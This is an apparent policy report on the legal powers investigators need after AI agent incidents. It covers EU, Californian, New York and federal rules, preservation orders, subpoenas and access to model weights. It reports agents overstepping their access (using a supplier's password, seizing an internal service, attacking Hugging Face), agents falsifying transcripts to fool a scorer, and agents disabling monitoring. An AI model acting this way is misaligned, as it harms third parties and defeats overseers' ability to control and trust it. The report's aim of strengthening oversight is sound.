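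The freight broker's reruns couldn't favour one cause over another because every run used the same files. The agent logged in with the supplier's password in four runs out of ten. Suppose the broker now restores the end of the long email, where the supplier asked for the password to be deleted, and the agent logs in zero times out of ten. If the restored text made no difference, all four logins would fall in the runs without it only about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but a hundred runs of each would be far more convincing. A large drop would support the software fault that cut off the email as the cause, while an unchanged login rate would make the missing text a poor explanation.

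Investigators do not always need a copy of the weights, since the broker could run this test through the provider's ordinary service if the provider still offered the same version. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or specially built connections to the model. A preserved copy that the developer runs under supervision would allow most of the same experiments. With direct access, investigators could also check that the model is the right one, compare it with earlier versions, switch off filters that were absent during the incident, and look at its internal activity as a further clue.

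To rerun an incident, the investigator needs the original scaffolding, tools and documents as well as the model, and the reconstruction may leave out a detail that mattered. The model may also recognise the test and behave better than it did in the incident. If the agent attacks in 60 of 100 faithful reruns, the investigator has good evidence that the model is prone to attack in those conditions, but still cannot be certain what caused the attack in the original incident.

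## What can authorities demand under present laws and bills?

The developer often holds everything an investigator needs to rerun an incident. Across the European Union, the United States and Britain, only the European Commission has a legal power in force specifically for getting access to general-purpose AI models. It acquired that power on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Everyone else has to use older tools, such as subpoenas and search warrants, or ask the developer to cooperate voluntarily.

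### The EU's rules on logs and incidents, mostly postponed

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems and another for general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. The high-risk rules contain most of what an investigator would want. They cover AI used as a safety component in regulated products, and AI for use in eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice.

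Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19 the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. An authority can demand the provider's logs under Article 21 if it gives its reasons.

Six months is a short time to keep logs that investigators may need. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May 2026. A company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted its May logs by the end of November, around the time California sued OpenAI.

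Article 73 covers serious incidents, including a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider investigates its own system.

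A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the act's closest equivalent to the NTSB's rule on wreckage, but it is much weaker. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so it could notify them and retrain the model the same day. The act's limit also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a company that wipes a machine to shut out an attacker could argue that it was not investigating.

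Article 74 lets national authorities see the provider's documentation and its training and testing data, remotely if appropriate. They can get source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the act's requirements, and only after tests based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient.

Almost none of this helps an investigator today. The EU has delayed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too.

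Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent is not necessarily a high-risk system, so many agents will fall outside these rules even then. The freight broker's agent in the earlier example reconciled invoices, which is not on the list of high-risk uses. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would therefore not require the broker to keep the transcript in which the agent decided to use a supplier's password.

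### What the Commission can already demand

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, their providers have had to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Commission's own powers came a year later. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents the act requires a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to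 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In principle, a group like METR could therefore examine a model with access backed by the threat of a fine, instead of on terms set by the developer.

The article does not mention weights, though, and access through an API would let the Commission rerun the model but not examine its internal activity. The powers are for checking compliance and assessing risk, so an inquiry into why one incident happened would have to fit one of those purposes. The Commission has no duty to open such an inquiry or to publish its findings.

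A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, specifies the reporting deadlines that Article 55 leaves vague. Signatories promise a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to submit a final version within 60 days after that.

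The code calls for a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them, and signatories keep the incident documentation for at least five years. These are the best reporting terms of any regime here, but the developer writes the analysis.

### Did the EU rules cover the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the incident, according to GovAI. If the code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to do so, five days after its staff connected the intrusion to its own agents.

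The act may not have covered most of what happened, because most of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the duty to report extended only to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that the other agents ran on. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's servers went beyond research and testing. Both positions seem arguable, and the Commission's power to demand access to the research model, which METR never got to run, depends on which is right.

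OpenAI agreed its terms with METR on 29 July, four days before the Commission's powers began. GovAI points out that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. So even a developer that reports promptly and in full might never have to answer questions from anyone outside the AI Office.

### California's law and its threshold

California was the first US state to require reports of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

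At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. The law has four triggers:

| Trigger in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No injuries |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk": death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Far below either figure |
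| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did. The attack fell outside the definition only because it did not cause enough damage.

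Snow may have dismissed the fourth trigger too quickly. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", not all evaluations, as Mission Local's description implies. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and METR later found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts.

The agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI maintains that the manipulation it observed did not affect its monitors' logs. A lawyer could also dispute whether any of it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. But METR did not learn of the successful falsification until mid-August, and when Snow spoke, the public record did not contain the evidence most directly relevant to the question.

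The state had little means of finding it. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. Members of the public, presumably including victims like Hugging Face, can also file reports, but the office may ignore them. The act gives the office no power to demand a transcript, enter a building or run a model, and it doesn't require developers to keep logs. Its only retention rule is that developers who redact a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years.

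In effect, the developer decides whether its own incident qualifies. If it wrongly decides that the incident doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if someone discovers the error. Reports to the office are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't see who has reported what. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

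The office's spokesperson defended the narrow scope to Mission Local, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, since an office with too many minor reports would probably miss the serious ones. But the threshold also excludes an attack by 700 agents on another company, which is hard to call minor. OpenAI itself has since called for the law to be strengthened.

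Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of developers' safety practices, which SB 53 does not require. Auditors might have asked about the warnings that OpenAI received in June and early July, although an audit differs from an incident investigation.

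SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection does not cover outside evaluators.

The omission may matter in practice. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them said they had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research for the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. Even if the firings were justified, the next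 employee in that job has reason to share less.

### What a subpoena added

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to investigate. His office opened a formal inquiry into the incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A state court can enforce such a subpoena. According to Duball, the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

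Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the figures are right, state lawyers learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about, though the two numbers may rest on different definitions of losing control. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave investigators the figure in response to the subpoena or volunteered it.

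Even so, the gap is relevant to OpenAI's claim that the attack was an outlier. METR could not check that claim under the scope it had agreed to, but a prosecutor did not have to accept that scope.

The suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the community shares. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

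Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. This incident seems closer to SB 53's fourth trigger than the Hugging Face attack was because, at least as described, it did not happen during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The state would still have to show increased catastrophic risk.

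A lawsuit is poorly suited to finding a cause, since Bonta's lawyers can win without establishing one. The evidence they collect may stay sealed for years, and OpenAI's staff now have a strong reason to let counsel answer questions. None of the protections that encourage companies to speak freely to the NTSB apply in a lawsuit.

### New York, Illinois and the federal gap

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to the attack. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The main differences are that New York sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

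Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) observes that state AI laws as a group impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give no one the power to halt a running system. In a survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system, and none with a complete account of what must be preserved when someone stops one. The second finding is more worrying for investigators, because evidence may disappear during an emergency shutdown.

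No federal statute requires a developer to report an AI incident as such, but the federal government can act forcefully through other laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Cutting off access to a model does not explain why it misbehaved, however. Federal prosecutors could subpoena logs if they suspected a crime, and so could a congressional committee. An individual member of Congress can only ask, as Representative Casar did.

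The White House has so far preferred promises from AI companies to legal requirements. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump that includes independent auditing and stronger internal oversight. Duball describes the accord as nonbinding.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours.

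The FRONTIER Act's triggers resemble California's but drop the injury requirements. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists unauthorised access to model weights or their theft, harm from a catastrophic risk, deception of the developer, and "loss of control". An agent escaping a sealed test would probably count as loss of control, although the summary doesn't define the term.

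On that reading, the bill would have required a report well before the attack. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. If that counts as loss of control, and if the reporting period began that day, OpenAI would have had to tell a federal official by 8 July. An agent found the Hugging Face credentials two days later, on 10 July.

It is less clear what the under secretary could have done about the incident. Until regulations add more, a report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. On one close reading, the bill grants no investigative authority, so the under secretary could not issue subpoenas or demand documents. The under secretary would have received a short notice about a compromised server, with no right to see any transcripts.

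The bill does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days provisionally and then 90. But the government would still have to rely on the developer for an account of what the model had done.

Private firms might provide some of the missing access. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would each have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously, and it would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. The organisation would already know the developer's systems when an incident occurred, but the developer would also be its client, which could compromise its independence. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, because the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether these organisations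 remain independent.

The bill would replace state rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Companies would have one deadline and one set of definitions. But if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, because the bill does not make the ban depend on those duties.

As of early September, the FRONTIER Act had only been introduced and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September, St. George (2026) expected no vote on AI regulation soon, in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. None of the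 11 bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with this Congress.

A narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, dated 25 June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. This bill, too, is mainly about reporting. The two bills for a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board are the ones that would create an investigator, and one of them is for hacks carried out by AI.

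### Britain

Britain has no counterpart to SB 53 or to the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute has more technical skill than most regulators, but it is part of a government department, has no statutory powers and tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute could not have ordered Anthropic to hand over anything when its test of Claude Mythos 5 went wrong in July.

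Under general powers, British police can apply to a court for evidence of a crime, and the data protection regulator can demand information when an incident involves personal data. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed that essential services, large data centres and certain technology suppliers hit by a serious cyber incident send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The bill would help victims report an AI attack, but it would mostly not cover a developer whose model attacked someone else.

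### Where compulsory access exists

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Report due | Who looks into it | Power to compel logs, code or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | The provider, then a national authority | Logs and training data; source code as a last resort |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; Commission powers since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The provider; the Commission if it chooses | Documents, information, and access to the model and source code; weights not mentioned |
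| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The state reviews reports | None |
| California attorney general | In use against OpenAI | – | The attorney general | Records, by subpoena; no known demand for weights |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state office | Mainly duties to report and disclose |
| US, FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee when last listed | 72 hours | Nobody specified | None, on one close reading |
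| Britain | No AI-specific duty | – | Police or regulators, under general laws | Only through those general laws |

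## What further legal access would an investigator need, and what limits it?

An investigator would first need the power to order a developer to preserve its logs and model unchanged on the day of an incident. No AI-specific law in the EU, the United States or Britain clearly grants that power. The investigator would then need to obtain the records, enter the premises, question staff, get evidence held by other companies, and run the model. Two lawsuits unrelated to rogue agents give a fair idea of how these powers work when a company resists.

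### Freezing the logs and the model

A preservation order is a legal command to keep specified records and models unaltered. After an agent incident, it should cover the inference logs, transcripts, monitor alerts and scaffolding, and the exact version of the model with the filters and settings it ran under. The weights are easy to preserve because a trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Logs are harder to preserve because companies delete them routinely and responders wipe machines to shut out an intruder. An order could let responders wipe a machine once someone has copied its disk.

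The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they warned the court that OpenAI might be deleting the logs. The court declined to order OpenAI to keep all of them, but asked whether it could set some aside or anonymise them. When the publishers asked again, OpenAI complained that they wanted it to keep everything, relevant or not.

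On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Someone who had directed an agent to attack a company would have a similar reason to delete their chats.

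The order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and about four months after the warning about deletion. An incident investigator cannot wait that long. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased its agents' earlier messages. The switch came ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so even an order issued that day would have been too late to save those messages. The duty to preserve should begin when the developer discovers the incident, as it does for an airline after a crash, and the investigator's order can then extend or narrow it.

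The main objection is users' privacy, which is a much stronger reason not to read records than not to keep them. Wang's order required OpenAI to store the deleted chats separately. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that "segregation beats destruction". The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under a compromise that excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. This exclusion was sensible in a copyright case, where a sample is enough, but in an incident investigation it could leave out the one account that mattered.

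Privacy also matters less when a developer's own test goes wrong, because the transcripts record what the agents did, not customers' conversations. The transcripts may still contain private data that the agents stole.

### Making the company hand records over

OpenAI fought harder over producing the logs. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it accuses the newspaper of invading users' privacy and says the newspaper originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered to search its logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that offer and ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations with personal details removed. Stein affirmed her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

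The Hugging Face investigation suggests that Wang was right, because OpenAI's first search for transcripts missed most of the relevant activity. An investigator should get the full set of records, or a random sample if the full set is too large.

A random sample can still have gaps. The 20 million logs leave out temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the company installed a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

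Redacting records can hinder an investigation as much as deleting them. According to MediaPost, the publishers told the judge that OpenAI had blacked out the web addresses of their articles. The addresses and credentials in an agent's transcript show which server the agent attacked and how it got in. Investigators need to see these details under a duty of confidence, with redactions made only in the published version.

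On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company kept deleting logs after the preservation order, and that for two years it wrongly told the court it could not search its training data and logs efficiently. They say the truth came out in April, when an OpenAI representative testified for a second time. The court had ordered him back because he was poorly prepared the first time. Before the publishers filed this request, the dispute had already involved at least 14 motions and 11 hearings.

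These are the publishers' allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson called them "blatantly false" (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In August the company argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on sanctions by early December. As of 2 November, it had also not decided the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

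The publishers want the court to find that the missing logs would have shown extensive copying. Courts sometimes do this, and it gives companies a good reason to keep records. But it is a poor remedy for an investigator trying to establish a cause. If a developer lost its transcripts and the investigator therefore presumed a misaligned action, the finding would penalize the developer, but the next company to run the same model would learn nothing from it. Daily fines and a public statement of what is missing would put pressure on the developer without inventing a cause.

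### When a company says it has nothing

Fines work only if somebody knows the company is withholding information. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped, drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

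Tesla repeatedly denied having crash data that the plaintiffs wanted, but a forensic expert they hired recovered it. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*, the company said it had mistakenly believed it didn't have the data. That may be true, but an investigator who accepted the first denial would not have obtained the data.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Of the $243 million award, $200 million was punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending as of its latest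 update on 9 July. The Chamber's coalition and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) both filed briefs for Tesla that day. Even if the court reverses the verdict and the award is lost, an outsider still found data that Tesla had denied having.

The victims of an AI agent could rarely hire an expert to examine the machines that ran the model, because those machines belong to the developer or its cloud host. Someone with legal authority would have to examine them instead.

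### Entry and interviews

A power of entry would let investigators copy records with their own tools and see systems that nobody had thought to mention. During three weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make agent traffic bypass the company's monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding to argue that evaluators should have the access an employee would have, and adds that staff often know things that aren't written down.

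In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away, though they can get one on weaker grounds than the police would need. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it held that a business must be able to challenge a demand for its records before the authorities punish it for refusing. The Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms dealing, but it read that exception narrowly in *Patel*, so Congress would take a risk by assuming that AI qualifies.

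These rules delay an inspection but don't prevent one. A statute could let a judge approve entry within hours, and the preservation duty forbids the developer from deleting anything in the meantime.

The right against self-incrimination limits interviews more than access to records. The Fifth Amendment protects individuals, not companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if the records incriminate that person. Agent transcripts are presumably company records, so nobody could withhold them on this ground. An engineer who ignored an alert could still refuse to discuss it. The government can compel testimony by granting immunity, but that may ruin a later prosecution, so prosecutors would want a say in whether to grant it. Most engineers probably have more reason to fear losing their jobs than going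 to prison, so witnesses would need protection from being fired.

### Evidence the developer does not hold

According to the publishers' letter, OpenAI told the court that it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of the logs of business customers' ChatGPT accounts. If that is correct, an order to the developer would not produce those logs. In the freight broker's case, an investigator would need one order for the model provider's record of the exact inputs, another for the broker's emails and scaffolding, and a third for the supplier's server logs. The orders should be issued at the same time because the broker is a possible suspect.

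The letter also alleges that OpenAI had destroyed virtually all its API logs. Many agents call their model through an API, so losing these logs could hinder an incident investigator more than losing the consumer chats.

A cloud host is a useful second source of evidence because it usually has less to hide than the customer. An order could require the host to copy the customer's disks, and the machine's memory if it is still running, without warning the customer. The host may be unable to read the copies if the customer encrypted the data.

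When an operator runs an open-weight (downloadable) model on its own machines, an order to the original developer would produce almost nothing. The investigator would have to find the machine through network records and then seize it, or get a copy from the host. If the operator ran the published version unchanged, the investigator can download the same weights without negotiating for them and start testing, but a modified model can only be tested from the operator's copy.

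**Foreign developers.** Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can make a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act does not help with a developer that has no American presence. The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, which at least gives officials someone to serve papers on. The EU can also threaten those providers' access to its market. AI has no equivalent of the aviation treaty that sets out which country investigates, so an investigator facing an uncooperative foreign government would have only the victims' records and any open weights.

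**Classified deployments.** When an armed force or intelligence agency runs the model, the logs may be secret and the developer may never have seen them. The NTSB's duty to investigate crashes of government aircraft excludes those operated by the armed forces or intelligence agencies, which is a precedent for leaving such cases out. A better arrangement would let investigators with security clearances examine the records and publish an unclassified finding that acknowledges something was left out. Readers would have to take more on trust, but the alternative is that the agency investigates itself.

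### Four ways to reach the weights

Investigators could rerun the model under any of four arrangements, and the choice decides how much they must take on the developer's word.

| Arrangement | What investigators can verify | What they must take on trust | Risk of theft or leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the developer | How often the behaviour recurs when they change the instructions or evidence | That the right model is answering, with no added filter | Low for plain queries; higher if the connection exposes the model's internals |
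| Supervised work on site | The same, plus internal activity, earlier versions and the surrounding systems | That the developer has shown them every relevant system | Low for the weights; staff may reveal other secrets |
| Secured enclave | The results of agreed experiments, and that the weights did not change between them | That the loaded weights are those from the incident | Low if the hardware is sound |
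| Copy held by the state | Anything the copy allows, for as long as the state keeps it | That the developer supplied the right copy | Highest, because thieves have a second target |

Queries are cheap and quick, and would have been enough to rerun OpenAI's agents without letting them see one another's messages. But the developer sees every query and can work out which explanation the investigators favour. Remote access also exposes login credentials to the internet. Charnock and colleagues warn that intruders who gained deeper access could steal weights, remove safety controls or plant backdoors.

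They prefer on-site work, where the developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what leaves the building. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work this way, with a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers and take no copies away. Some US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised, and an AI investigator could face a similar wait before joining a competitor.

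This answers most of the trade-secret objection. Training data is also mainly sensitive in bulk, as Charnock and colleagues note, so investigators could inspect a sample of the tasks a developer used to train its model.

The copyright case shows the risk of letting a developer control the inspection. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which the court described as "very tightly controlled". The publishers complain of dozens of emails and calls and repeated trips across the country. A statute on incident investigations should let investigators decide which tests to run and how long to stay. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer might keep the right to withdraw from a voluntary assessment before its findings are published. That right may persuade companies to volunteer, but it would make a compulsory investigation pointless.

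A secured enclave is a sealed computing environment that neither the developer nor the investigators fully control. The developer loads encrypted weights, the investigators submit an experiment, and only approved results come out. The hardware can also report a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. This suits a dispute in which the two sides distrust each other. It is less suitable for open-ended work, because someone has to approve each experiment, and adapting a leading model and its tools to run there could take a long time.

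A copy of the model's weights held by the state would protect the evidence if the developer went bankrupt or was accused of tampering. But the state would hold a model that may be very good at hacking, and its own agencies might want to use it. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key between the developer and a court would reduce both dangers. A sealed backup like this seems worth having after the worst incidents. For routine work, supervised access on site lets investigators do nearly as much at far less risk.

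Whichever arrangement they use, investigators who rerun a model would give it another chance to repeat what it did. The rerun could cause another incident unless it uses a convincing imitation of the internet with no connection to the real one.

### Two proposals

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system for the most extreme dangers. Before releasing a leading model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks such as helping novices attack a power grid. Any event that weakened a claim in this case would count as an incident, whether or not it did harm. US rules for genetic engineering similarly require laboratories to report an organism's escape from containment within 24 hours, even if nobody falls ill.

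The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and then use an "intelligence-gathering" authority to obtain documents, extensive black-box access and some white-box access to find the cause. Ortega accepts that no method can reliably read a model's reasons from its internals, and wants white-box access mainly to speed up tests of the model's behaviour. A "security-strengthening" authority would let the agency order every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

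In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it. Twenty days after the report, when the danger is over, the agency obtains the complete log, including the chain of thought, and finds that the criminal used a new trick to get past a filter. It then varies the input and watches the logits, the model's scores for each possible next piece of text, to see which words made the trick work.

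The example is easier than the incidents of 2026 because a human attacker is known from the start, and it assumes that the logs still exist after 20 days. The proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. As it stands, it would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega leaves open-weight models for later work and concedes that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. The agency might counter this by reviewing each case before release.

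Giving one agency the authority both to investigate incidents and to order safeguards would also create a conflict of interest. If a model got past a safeguard that the agency had ordered, the agency would be investigating its own decision. The NTSB avoids this conflict by leaving rulemaking to other agencies.

GovAI's September 2026 brief is based on actual incidents. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. Sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to whoever is responsible for them, and plan fixes, with follow-up checks and lessons shared across the industry.

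Specifying the data may be the most valuable of these recommendations because every other power depends on it. It would also fill the gap on log-keeping in California's law.

GovAI's remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Charnock and colleagues illustrate the legal risk to companies with a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on the bank's own data breach. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

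If reporting an attack gave a developer immunity for the attack, the developer could escape liability by filing a report, and the victim would have to cover the losses. A narrower protection would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but still let them sue over the underlying conduct. Hugging Face could then still sue OpenAI, with its own server logs as evidence.

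## What has to be recorded before an incident happens?

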